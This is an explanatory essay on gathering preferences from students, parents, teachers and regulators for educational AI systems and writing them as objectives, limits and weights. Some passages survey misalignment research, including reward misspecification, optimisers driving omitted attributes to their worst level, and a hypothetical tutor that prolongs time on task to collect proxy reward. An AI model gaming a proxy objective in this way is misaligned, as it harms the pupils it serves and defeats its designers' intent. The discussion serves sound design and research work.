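# Finding out what students, teachers, parents and regulators want from AI decision systems in education, and writing it as objectives

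## Decision systems in education and what it means to state a preference

An AI decision system in education is software that makes or recommends decisions about students, families or staff. School districts use these systems to fill school places and set timetables, and universities use them to screen applicants and spot students who may drop out. Other systems mark essays and tutor pupils. These systems use quite different methods. A matching rule is a fixed procedure that pairs people with places, usually from ranked lists. An optimisation algorithm (an optimiser, or solver) searches a large set of possible plans for the one with the best score. A learned model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past data, most often to predict something about a person, such as next term's grade.

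None of these systems can run until someone has defined a good result. Stakeholders should define it, meaning everyone the decisions affect and everyone responsible for them. But they express their wishes in remarks, complaints, form entries and regulations, which someone has to turn into numbers and conditions.

### The main kinds of system and who has a stake in them

| System | One decision it makes or recommends | Usual method |
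|---|---|---|
| School assignment | Which of the schools on her list offers a pupil a seat | Matching rule |
| Timetabling | Whether a middle school starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30 | Optimisation |
| Admissions | Whether a university invites an applicant to interview | Learned model, or a points formula |
| Grading | What mark an essay receives | Learned model |
| Early warning of dropout | Whether an adviser phones a first-year student this week | Learned model |
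| Tutoring | Which exercise a pupil sees next | Learned model, sometimes one that learns from rewards |

Some of these uses get much more research than others. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) reviews 62 papers that propose algorithms for universities and colleges. Nineteen were on predicting dropout, 18 on predicting grades, seven on advising students about courses, three on assessing assignments and two on admissions. The count covers research proposals in one publisher's library, not systems in use, and it leaves out schools. Stakeholders were involved in developing the model in only three of the 62 papers, all of them on course advising.

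The same decision affects people differently. A student may have a place, a mark or an hour of sleep at stake, and one flagged by an early-warning system may get a helpful phone call or be labelled. Teachers have their working hours and professional judgement to protect. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), a study of software that sets school start times, describes a parent who cares mainly about one child's school, a principal who worries about after-school programs and a transport coordinator who wants to keep costs down.

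Unlike the other groups, regulators express what they want as rules, such as a ban on using some characteristic, a duty to give reasons, or a maximum journey time. Such rules are already relevant to existing designs. McConvey and colleagues found that in 27 of the 62 papers, the algorithm used at least one protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Whether a particular use breaks a rule is a legal question that a designer cannot settle by asking students how much they mind.

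### Ten terms and one sentence

A parent might tell the district, "my child's school should not start too early." This preference could apply to the test problem in Drossman and colleagues, a simplified version of San Francisco's. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each take one of three start times, 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables.

| Term | Meaning | In the parent's case |
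|---|---|---|
| Need | What a person must have to fare well, whether or not they ask for it | Enough sleep for the child |
| Value | What a person cares about for its own sake | The child's health |
| Preference | A person's ranking of outcomes, or of ways of deciding, at a given time | 8:40 above 7:50 |
| Requirement | A condition that somebody with authority insists on | A board policy that no middle school starts before 8:00 |
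| Measure | A number that stands in for something people care about | The school's start time in minutes after midnight |
| Utility | A number for how much a person values an outcome | 0 for 7:50, 0.5 for 8:40, 1 for 9:30 |
| Weight | How much one measure counts against another | How many extra buses a later start is worth |
| Limit | A condition a decision must meet whatever the objective says; in mathematics, a constraint | 7:50 is closed to this school |
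| Objective | The quantity a system makes as large or as small as possible | A district-wide score for crowding, disruption and start-time wishes |
| Reward | The score that training teaches a learning system to increase | A point for each proposed timetable that the parent accepts |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y". The parent's sentence names no alternative, and it leaves open whether she would still object to 7:50 if a later start came with a much longer bus ride. She has stated a partial preference, about one aspect of the timetable. A total preference would rank whole timetables, taking into account everything she thinks relevant. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) argues that preferences in economics are, and should be, total. A solver that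 ranks whole timetables also needs a total preference, which designers usually build as a weighted sum of partial ones. This works only if the partial preferences do not interact. For example, a late start must be worth the same to her whether or not the school runs a breakfast club.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values, which are supposed to be what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on how people currently understand their options. If a parent who prefers a 9:30 start learns that it would leave her child alone at home for an hour, her preference may change while her concern for the child stays the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites this instability as a reason not to treat preferences as the final target. It recommends that a system with a narrow job meet standards suited to that job. A timetable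 would then have to meet a standard for what a good timetable does for pupils, as well as reflect what families asked for.

Utilities are usually less exact than they look. If we know only that the parent ranks 9:30 above 8:40 above 7:50, the numbers 2, 1, 0 and 100, 1, 0 represent her ranking equally well. Measuring the gaps between the options requires separate evidence, which economists classically get from choices between gambles. Drossman and colleagues gave some of their simulated stakeholders the values 1, 0.5 and 0, which assumes that moving from 7:50 to 8:40 matters exactly as much as moving from 8:40 to 9:30. That is probably wrong for a parent whose complaint is about 7:50.

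The choice between a weight and a limit matters more than any of this. In simplified form, the best timetable for one of their stakeholders is the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

α × (largest number of students who start at the same time) + β × (average change in start time, in minutes) − γ × (1 if the child's school starts at 8:40 or later, otherwise 0)

The number of students who start together is a proxy for bus costs, and the average change in start time is a proxy for disruption. The weights are α, β and γ. In an invented example, α = 0.01 and β = 1. Timetable A starts the child's school at 7:50, has 2,000 students starting together and changes start times by 15 minutes on average, so it scores 20 + 15 = 35. Timetable B moves the school to 8:40, with 2,100 students and an average change of 18 minutes, so it scores 21 + 18 − γ = 39 − γ. B has the lower, better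 score only if γ is above 4. A limit that forbids the school from starting at 7:50 would rule out A however many extra buses B needs. We can't tell from the parent's sentence whether she meant a weighted preference or a limit.

### Four steps from a want to a computation

A parent's preference goes through four stages before it affects a timetable: what the parent wants, what she says, what somebody records and what the system computes. A different error can enter at each stage.

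What people want may itself rest on a misjudgement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those people have adjusted to fit what they expect to get. A parent who has never known a school to start after 8:00 may think 8:00 is late. Other people have no settled preference until they see a proposal. The transport coordinator in Drossman and colleagues may not know how much disruption is tolerable before seeing what it would save.

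When parents state what they want, their typical error is to leave something out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Drossman and colleagues measured the problem using language models as simulated stakeholders, each with a hidden utility function. A scheduling assistant found a timetable that was best for the stakeholder in 16.7% of cases after a single message, and in 65.1% after a back-and-forth conversation. Telling the simulated stakeholders to put everything into the first message raised the single-message figure only to 26.3%. Real parents may leave out more, or different things, so these results support asking more than once but are weak evidence of how much any parent omits.

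Recording a preference can introduce misspecification, where the formal version differs from what the person meant. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such mistakes into three types, all of which can occur when the parent's sentence is recorded. The weight may be wrong, as when a clerk enters γ = 3 for a parent who would have said 5. The measure may capture the wrong thing, as when the district records when lessons start but the parent cares about when her child has to get up. Or the measure may be too narrow, covering pupils who walk but not those who ride a bus. Wrong measures are common in this field. In 18 of the papers reviewed by McConvey and colleagues, researchers used activity on a course website, such as clicks and logins, as a stand-in for students' engagement without questioning the assumption.

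Finally, the computation may contain an implementation error. Drossman and colleagues report a conversation in which an assistant that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal, who had no way to spot the problem, agreed, and the new code exempted one school from the rule that every school gets exactly one start time. Replacing free-form code with four fixed tools made that mistake impossible.

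Social scientists use a similar chain to measure things like democracy or anxiety. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes it as going from a loose background concept to a defined concept, then to an instrument and its measurements, with checks back to the earlier steps. The checks matter here too, because a solver can return a provably optimal timetable for a preference that the clerk recorded incorrectly.

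### Stated and revealed preference

A district can ask the parent what she prefers, which gives a stated preference, or infer it from what she has chosen, which gives a revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. Hausman calls revealed preference theory completely untenable, though Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma object. Even if Hausman is right, the district can still use the parent's choices as evidence of what she prefers.

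Stated and revealed preferences are biased in different ways. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises older literature as showing that stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers. Revealed preferences reflect the situation in which people had to choose.

Ellis and Huang compared people's past choices with their written instructions as guides to what they want. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 more choices. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choice data, so instructions can convey the information, but people find it hard to write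 them well. Choices worked better for about half the participants and instructions for a quarter. Participants who had to pick one of the two did no better than chance at picking the one that worked better for them.

I would not carry the three-point gap over to schools.

Observed choices are most informative about preferences when people choose often and have real alternatives. Lottery players see the odds and choose repeatedly, but a family picks a secondary school once per child, from whatever is on offer. A parent who puts her child on a 6:50 bus reveals little about her view of early starts if every nearby school that starts later is full.

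### Why an optimiser magnifies small errors

A school secretary who reads "not too early" will not move the first lesson to two in the afternoon, because people use custom and common sense to fill the gaps in an instruction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this with contract law, where outside institutions supply the terms that the parties left unwritten. It contrasts this with a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes and therefore ignores a vase in its path. Technical researchers broadly agree that nobody wants AI to be so extremely literal, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). A language model can recover some of what was left unsaid by asking questions, but the solver behind it works only with the objective and the limits.

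*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically why optimisation makes omissions from an objective more harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the objective mentions only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a solution, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce one further, use the freed resources to improve a mentioned attribute, and score higher. Suppose a district's objective counts buses and start times but not the minutes pupils spend on board. Longer rides save buses, so the solver lengthens them until something stops it. A human planner with the same incomplete brief would have stopped much sooner. The result depends on the competition for resources, so an omitted attribute may come to no harm if preserving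 it takes no resources from the mentioned ones. The result also suggests a use for limits, since a 45-minute cap on rides would restrict how far the solver could lengthen them.

Search magnifies random error as well. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. If three timetables are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest score will be 0.85 too high on average. With 59,049 timetables, the average overestimate would be above four, though real errors are not independent, since similar timetables share them. A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) cautions that the mistake is believing the highest estimate, and that choosing the option with that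 estimate need not be a bad decision.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite set of outcomes, none of them perfect, there is an objective that misvalues at most one outcome and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst one. For the ten schools, an objective could be right about 99.998% of timetables and still lead to the worst timetable. The theorem does not show that ordinary mistakes tend to produce such objectives.

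Giving an AI system even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead it to neglect the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal, and must then wait a long time before it can receive more reward. If the intermediate state carries a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. A tutoring program that is rewarded slightly for time on task, as a means to learning, could similarly score highest by prolonging that time instead of helping students learn.

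Most known cases are much milder than these theorems might suggest. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most published examples of systems exploiting a flawed objective are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They expect the danger to grow with the system's capability. A start-time solver is a narrow tool, and a district can show families a draft schedule before it takes effect. An automated essay mark or a dropout flag may reach a student before staff have looked at it, which leaves less opportunity to fix a flawed objective before it affects someone.

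## Choosing whom to involve and finding out what matters to them

An optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, and designers often leave something out because they never spoke to the people it matters to. For example, a district that consults only its transport staff may not hear about the pupil who has to get a younger brother to school before her own bus leaves.

Many schools do not ask parents for their views on AI tools. The National Parents Union (2026), an American advocacy group, commissioned a polling firm to survey 1,511 parents of public school pupils in February 2026. Fifty-seven per cent said their child's school had not asked parents for input or feedback on AI tools that school year, 30% said it had, and 13% were unsure. Most wanted a part in the decisions. Forty per cent felt they knew enough to take part, 39% wanted to but needed more information, and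 only 16% preferred to leave the matter to the school. The 57% is a rough figure because the firm recruited online, in English and without random sampling, and some parents may have missed an email from the school. In a British poll by the TUC, the federation of trade unions, 38% of parents reported active consultation on AI in their child's education, although 80% trusted educators to make the decisions.

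### Listing the people affected

A designer choosing whom to involve can start by listing the people affected by a single decision. For an admissions model, these are the accepted and rejected applicants, the staff who read their files, and the lecturers who will teach the new students. Rejected applicants are easy to overlook because they never enrol.

In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) separate direct stakeholders, such as pupils and teachers, from indirect ones, such as parents and school staff. Their framework, Co-PALE (Contextualized Perceptions for the Adoption of LLMs in Education), is for schools considering tools built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Users first list the stakeholders, then describe the setting (age group, subject and the tool's purpose), then state the goals, and only then record how each group perceives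 the tool. When the researchers showed the framework to university teachers, one identified a student's roommates as stakeholders, because the student might reveal their address by pasting a CV into a chatbot. Parents named children with disabilities as a group that schools leave out.

Research on AI tools in education has covered only some of the groups involved. Fuligni and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of what people think of language-model tools in education. Students took part in 31 of them, mostly at university level, and only four studies included school pupils. Teachers took part in 12, and parents and school administrators in none. Who takes part affects which concerns come up. Students complained most often about accuracy, while teachers most often raised academic integrity, so a designer who read only the teachers' answers would address cheating first and might not consider wrong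 answers until much later.

Somebody still has to decide whom to invite within each group. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of involving the public, which differ on whom to include. Deliberation theory favours a random sample that roughly represents the range of views in a population. Participatory design, which grew out of workplace labour organising, often seeks out marginalised people on purpose. A random sample can show how common a concern is, but it easily misses rare ones. If one pupil in 50 uses a wheelchair, a random group of 20 pupils has a 67% chance of including no wheelchair user. A designer who wants to know how a timetable works for those pupils has to invite them deliberately. An open invitation doesn't solve the problem either, because some groups reply much more than others, as happened with a survey in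 Boston.

### When pupil and parent disagree

*Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports two surveys conducted in November 2025 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation. Among 1,100 young people aged 12 to 17, 52% called using AI for school assignments innovative and something to encourage, while 34% called it unethical. Among 1,244 parents, the split was nearly reversed, at 32% and 52%. About a third of each group agreed with the majority of the other group. The surveys used separate samples, so they can't show how often children disagree with their own parents.

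Designers have to decide at what age to ask children directly. England's Department for Education surveys pupils from year 7, which they enter at 11, and parents up to year 11, when pupils turn 16 (DfE, 2026). It therefore hears only from parents about younger children, from parents and pupils in years 7 to 11, and only from students after that. This arrangement settles whom to ask, but not whose answer counts when parents and children disagree. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, every child capable of forming a view has the right to express it and to have it given weight in line with their age and maturity. The convention sets no minimum age.

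In the National Parents Union survey, 79% of parents thought the law should require minors to get a parent's permission before using a chatbot. Pupils have less control. Fuligni and colleagues point out that school pupils, unlike university students, typically have no say in whether their school adopts a tool. They can't show that they dislike a tool by giving it up, so somebody has to ask them what they think of it.

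One workable rule is to ask people about what they know and are responsible for. Pupils know best what using the system is like, such as whether a hint comes too soon or a warning flag embarrasses them in front of friends, and even quite young children can describe this. Parents can better judge costs, travel and who may hold their child's data. Neither pupils nor parents can say whether the system improves learning; that has to be tested.

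Some disagreements will remain, and the designer should record both answers, because averaging a keen pupil's answer with an opposed parent's would represent neither view. A parent's refusal to let a company hold her child's records is naturally written as a limit. A pupil's dislike of interruptions can be written as a weight, and it seems reasonable for her answer to count for more each year and normally to decide such matters by 16. A district may prefer a different age, but it should choose one before it knows whose answer that age would favour.

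### Outcomes, objectives and whether to have a system at all

A consultation can ask people what outcome they want, what objective the system should have, or whether the system should exist. An answer to one of these questions is poor evidence about the others. For a software maths tutor, the outcome a pupil wants might be to finish her homework and understand it. The question about the objective is whether the tutor should aim for correct answers today or a good test score next month. The third question is whether the class should have a software tutor at all.

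Almost anyone can say what outcome they want, but choosing an objective takes more preparation because people need to see what each objective would lead the system to do. Designers can help by showing them sample decisions rather than formulas. People deciding whether the system should exist also need to know the alternatives, such as spending the same money on a teaching assistant.

Designers are most likely to skip the question of whether a system should exist at all. A parent who ranks three tutoring products has not agreed that her child should use any of them. Delgado and colleagues note that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people may only choose among options others have fixed. In a statement on the website of the AEP, the educational psychologists' union, British education unions ask that educators help decide which problems need solving and whether technology is the right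 solution.

Some objections can't be resolved by improving the objective. Fuligni and colleagues describe a student at Northeastern University who found that course materials appeared to come from ChatGPT and complained that she was paying to be taught by people. Better materials would not have resolved her complaint, which the university rejected.

When schools consult people also matters. In 2024, New York City's schools withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for Amira, an AI reading tutor, after the city's comptroller intervened over privacy and governance. By then, more than 46,000 pupils in 162 schools had reportedly used the tutor. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) mentions a Massachusetts principal who acted earlier, holding a parents' night about the school's AI policy before it became policy across the district. Such a meeting consults parents, rather than just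 informing them, only if their answers can still change the policy.

### Interviews

In an interview, people tell stories about particular events and express wishes they may never have put into words before. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes the early work on Lumilo, smart glasses for teachers whose classes use AI tutors. The researchers observed lessons, asked teachers to tell stories about using AI in class, and ran card-sorting exercises to learn what the teachers found difficult. They also asked what "superpowers" the teachers would want, so that the teachers wouldn't limit their answers to what they thought a computer could do.

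Teachers learned much of what they knew during these lessons by watching students' faces and body language. They wanted help that let them keep their eyes on the class, so a tablet dashboard would have got in the way. A designer who started with the data the tutor already collected could easily have built that dashboard.

To turn a transcript into a measure, an analyst marks each passage that expresses a concern and groups those that share one. She then asks what would have to change in the classroom to satisfy the speaker, and looks for something countable that would change with it. For example, one teacher who tried the glasses said that without them "I wouldn't have known this student was doing this at this time." A candidate measure would be the number of minutes a pupil spends stuck or off task before the teacher notices. It is only a candidate because a teacher might notice at once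 and sensibly decide to wait.

### Focus groups

In a focus group, people hear each other's concerns and add to them. Fuligni and colleagues held five in-person groups with 27 teachers at three universities in North America and Europe, and three online groups with 24 American parents of school-age children. Each session lasted about an hour. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on their familiarity with AI, watched a video about the Co-PALE framework, and then discussed the framework and their own experience. They didn't have to agree on or rank their concerns, so the sessions produced a range of concerns but no estimate of how many people share them.

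Both groups complained of inconsistent guidance. University teachers described programmes in which one course required AI and another treated it as plagiarism, and they did not know how to mark fairly when some students had used it and others had not. Parents' experiences varied widely. One had given consent and followed the whole process of introducing a tool, while another did not know that her daughter's high school allowed AI until the girl asked her to check some work.

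The concerns in the table come from these sessions. The measures are illustrations of how a designer might take the next step.

| Concern | Candidate measure | What the number would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use a language model may get better marks | Gap in marks between students with and without access to one, on the same task | Whether they used it to learn or to avoid the work |
| Parents want to know who sees their child's data | Number of outside organisations that can open a pupil's record | What those organisations do with it |
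| Schools may come to depend on tools they can't afford to keep | Yearly cost per pupil after the pilot ends | The disruption if the school drops the tool |
| Teachers may rely on the tool completely | Share of pupils' work that a teacher reads each week | How carefully she reads it |

Some concerns do not belong in such a table. Several parents wanted schools to treat them as partners before making a decision, instead of informing them afterwards. This is a condition on how the school decides, so no timetable or tutor can satisfy it.

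Some parents changed their minds during the session. One said that the positives of AI now slightly outweighed the negatives for her, which they had not at the beginning. Fuligni and colleagues take such shifts as a sign that the framework can help people discuss AI as well as record their concerns. But the shifts are hard for a designer to interpret, because an hour of discussion may have given this parent information she lacked, or she may have gone along with an enthusiastic group. The opening questionnaire covered familiarity with AI, not opinions of it, so the evidence of change is the parents' own recollection. A designer who ran similar groups could ask for views before the discussion, directly after it and again a month later.

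The parents were also unusual. On average, they rated their understanding of AI at 4.2 out of 5, and at least 19 of the 24 had a bachelor's degree or higher, compared with 37% of the National Parents Union's much larger sample. In that sample, 39% of parents said they needed more information before they could take part. Less confident parents might raise different concerns, or need longer to raise them.

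### Co-design with prototypes

People often find it easier to react to a working tool than to describe one. Holstein and Aleven developed Lumilo through a series of prototypes that teachers tried and changed. In the resulting version, a teacher looking across the room sees an icon above each pupil's head, such as a red question mark for one who seems unlikely to master a skill without help beyond the software. Teachers could call up more detail, and they valued seeing real examples of the pupil's recent errors, which they used to check the software's diagnosis and look for deeper causes.

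To test the prototypes without risk to pupils, the researchers invented Replay Enactments. They replayed recorded student work on the screens of an otherwise empty classroom while a teacher wearing the prototype acted out what she would do. If she wanted an alert to come earlier, a researcher could change the setting immediately and she could see the effect. This helps designers learn specific thresholds as well as teachers' general concerns. For example, a teacher who first asks to be told when someone is stuck might ask for an alert after two minutes without progress, once she has seen how many alerts a one-minute setting produces.

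Teachers may be wrong about which pupils need attention, however, and the researchers did not rely on their beliefs alone. They wrote down how they expected the tool to affect the teacher's behaviour, then the pupil's behaviour and finally learning, and checked this chain of effects in four pilot studies with 14 teachers and 304 pupils. Each link in such a chain suggests a measure, for instance how a teacher divides her time between pupils.

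The researchers then ran a classroom experiment with 343 middle-school pupils in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. They randomly assigned each class to have its teacher use the full glasses, glasses that showed pupils' screens but no analysis, or no glasses. Among the 286 pupils who attended throughout, those in classes with the full version learned most over two lessons on equations. Teachers with that version spent much more time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other classes, while high scorers did about as well as before. Some of the benefit came from the simpler glasses alone. The results support the finished tool, but no class used a tool designed without teachers, so the experiment can't show how much the co-design contributed.

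One incident from the pilots shows why a person may need to interpret a measure. Lumilo alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned of a break-up the weekend before. She let the student take the day off from maths. An optimiser rewarded for reducing off-task minutes would have received no reward for doing that.

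Teachers could eventually influence the tutor's behaviour as well. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes a hypothetical successor to Lumilo that teachers could instruct in ordinary language, for example to have a particular pupil explain her reasoning during homework. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool would work in class, but a designer could learn from a record of those instructions what teachers want the tutor to do differently.

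### Deliberation over past decisions

If an institution has records of its past decisions, people can discuss those decisions instead of principles. Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, tried this with admissions to a master's programme at an American public university. Nine students and seven faculty members used a web tool to build simple models from the records of 2,207 people who applied between 2013 and 2019. The aim was to improve human decisions, not to automate them. Students and faculty met separately so that no student had to disagree with someone who might later teach them.

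The sessions lasted two to two and a half hours and ran as follows:

1. Participants looked at 18 factors in the records, such as grades and whether an applicant was the first in the family to attend university. They also saw how strongly each factor predicted past decisions.
2. Each person marked every factor as one to include or exclude, gave a reason, and could flag that they were unsure.
3. The group discussed the factors and settled each one by majority vote. The facilitator broke ties to save time.
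4. The software fitted one model to each person's list and another to the group's list.
5. Participants compared the models' predictions with what the university had really decided for individual, anonymous applicants. When the two differed, the tool asked which they agreed with and why.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models helped people explain their views to each other, because everyone could refer to the same thing. The annotated list of factors is the most useful product for a designer. Factors that most people would include are candidate measures, and factors that people reject on principle are candidate limits. The university could not legally consider gender or ethnicity, for example, but the researchers left both in so that participants could see and discuss their influence.

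The models are a less reliable guide to what participants wanted. Each was a linear regression, which multiplies every factor by a weight and adds up the results. Participants chose the factors, but the software calculated the weights from past decisions. If earlier committees had relied heavily on test scores, any model that included test scores would tend to give them a large weight, even if the group that chose them thought test scores should count only a little. A designer would therefore have to ask participants separately how much each factor should matter.

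The records also limited the discussion. For privacy reasons they contained no essays or letters of recommendation, and the university had no information on how rejected applicants later fared. All nine students had been admitted, and a rejected applicant might have questioned factors that everyone present took for granted.

Members of the public can deliberate in a similar way without records. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes in-person and online sessions on AI in education that a Stanford team began in Washington, D.C., in March 2025. On the team's platform, people first consider the topic alone, then answer an AI agent that prompts them to reflect, and then see the spread of other users' opinions. This order is sensible because the team can learn what people think before other users' opinions influence them.

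### The case against consultation, and the designers' reply

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their work as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not let them make the important design decisions. Projects also used human or algorithmic proxies for the people affected. A designer who works this way gets only secondhand opinions on a few settings at a single point in time.

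Parts of this criticism apply to the projects described here. In Zhang and colleagues' sessions, the researchers had prepared the list of factors in advance, and admitted students in effect spoke for all applicants. Co-PALE includes a table rating how much each group cares about each kind of issue, and it rates parents' concern about the tool's effect on learning as only "medium". Fuligni and colleagues based the ratings on existing literature and practice, yet their own review had found no studies of parents. A school that relied on the table could overlook a parent who cares mostly about the effect on learning. Fuligni and colleagues also warn that institutions could use such frameworks to create an appearance of engagement. Drossman and colleagues' scheduling tests used an algorithm to simulate stakeholders, and it can't raise a concern that the researchers didn't think of.

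Designers reply that they have limited time and money. The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to give participants more power but felt held back by budgets and deadlines. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have chosen their own voting rule, but say this would have taken longer. This is a fair point, since a teacher who spends three evenings discussing software has less time for her pupils, and a project that takes ten evenings will mainly attract people with time to spare.

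Delgado and colleagues accept part of this reply in a summary they wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They advise designers not to treat participation as all or nothing, and to match the method and scope of people's input to its purpose. A short consultation may be enough to choose between two alert icons, but not to decide whether a district should predict which students will drop out, because the students flagged can't easily undo that decision later.

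Someone else sometimes has to speak for the people affected, especially young children. The designer can at least record, next to each candidate measure, who raised the concern behind it, when, and whether they spoke for themselves or for someone else. The people who raised the concern should see the measure before anyone weights it, and have a chance to say that it isn't what they meant.

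## Measuring preferences with surveys and comparisons

A designer can learn which concerns people have through interviews and focus groups. To set weights, she also needs to know how many people share each concern and how much of one thing they would give up for another. She can ask people to rate options one at a time, pick one of two options, or choose between packages whose features vary.

### Rating scales

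On a rating scale, people respond to each option or statement by choosing from a fixed set of answers, often from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each item takes a few seconds to answer, so a school can cover 20 concerns in one short form.

*When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* reports answers from about 93 students on who should mark their work. Sixty-nine agreed that they would want a human to review an AI's scores and feedback, and 24 disagreed. For high-stakes marking, only 14 preferred an AI to a human. Most of these students wanted a person involved, but they didn't have to give anything up to agree. A student who agreed might change her mind if human review added a week to the wait for her mark.

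Survey answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" give only an order, like a ranking of start times, so a sum of weighted scores has no meaning. Analysts often code the answers from 1 to 5 and average them, but Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, warn against this kind of arithmetic. Suppose two parents both rate timetable A at 4, and rate timetable B at 2 and 5. A wins on average, by 4 to 3.5. If the second parent's 5 should be a 10, B wins by 6 to 4, and nothing in her answer shows which number is right. Parents who feel equally strongly may also choose different answers.

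The order of questions and answers can affect the results too. In its survey of 1,527 parents in May and June 2026, the National Parents Union randomised the order of items and the direction of the answer scale, so that some parents saw "getting better" first and others saw "getting worse" first. Randomising spreads the effect of position across the answers, but it can't correct for the wording of the question.

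### Two surveys of American parents

Two July 2026 surveys of American parents appear to conflict. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports on one commissioned by the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, in which most parents seemed to want AI kept out of schools. In the other, run by the National School Choice Awareness Foundation (2026), most seemed to want schools to use it.

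| | Institute for Family Studies | National School Choice Awareness Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,000 parents of school-age children, through the polling firm YouGov | 2,053 parents of children aged 4 to 17, through SurveyMonkey's panel |
| Headline figure | 56% want schools to fully block students' use of AI | 76% favour at least some use of AI in schools |
| Other answers | About a quarter want AI less present than it is now | 19% want little or no AI; 4% are not sure |
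| Sponsor's position | Opposes turning classrooms into "labs for technological experiments" | Promotes school choice; says it takes no side on legislation |

Neither Terry's article nor the foundation's press release quotes the survey question behind its headline figure, but the answers they report cover different uses of AI. The institute's 56% is about use by students, while the foundation's 76% is about use in schools, which includes teachers using AI to plan lessons. According to the foundation's summary, *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026), the 76% combines 47% who want schools to actively integrate AI into learning with 30% who want limited or moderate use (the parts are rounded). A parent who would allow one supervised AI lesson a month could count towards the 76%. The lowest category, "little or no AI", groups parents who want a ban with parents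 who would accept a little.

This reading resolves some of the conflict. If both samples represent the same population, at least 32% of parents would give both headline answers, since 56% and 76% add up to 132%. Those parents could consistently want students blocked from using AI and teachers free to use it. But about 81% in the institute's survey wanted students blocked or AI less present, and 47% in the foundation's survey wanted active integration, so at least 28% would have to hold both views. That overlap is much harder to explain by the difference between students and teachers.

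The foundation's reported margin of error, 2.2 points, is far too small to account for the gap. The panels may have attracted different kinds of parents, and weighting by age and gender would not correct for differences in their comfort with technology. Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. The foundation's survey was about going back to school and asked parents about their excitement, their summer and their worries.

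Comparing answers within one sample avoids the problem of different panels. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 75% of parents supported "such a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools" and 25% opposed it. Support for the pause was 19 points higher than for the full block. A pause is a milder policy, and a parent whose school already uses AI could support a pause on new tools while keeping the old ones. Bans also vary in scope. According to the institute, New York City banned AI up to grade 8 for the school year, while Los Angeles banned it in all grades.

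Survey answers depend at least as much on which use of AI the question names. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026), a July survey of 2,006 registered voters, found that support for AI in schools ranged from 12% to 63% depending on the use. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 13.5% of parents of middle and high school pupils said schools should not teach responsible AI use at all.

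Sponsors can also claim more than their questions support. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) says that parents "don't want bans", citing findings that 1% want zero screen time for learning and 11% want screens banned from kindergarten to grade 2. Both figures are about screens in general, and a parent who welcomes a reading app could still want chatbots blocked.

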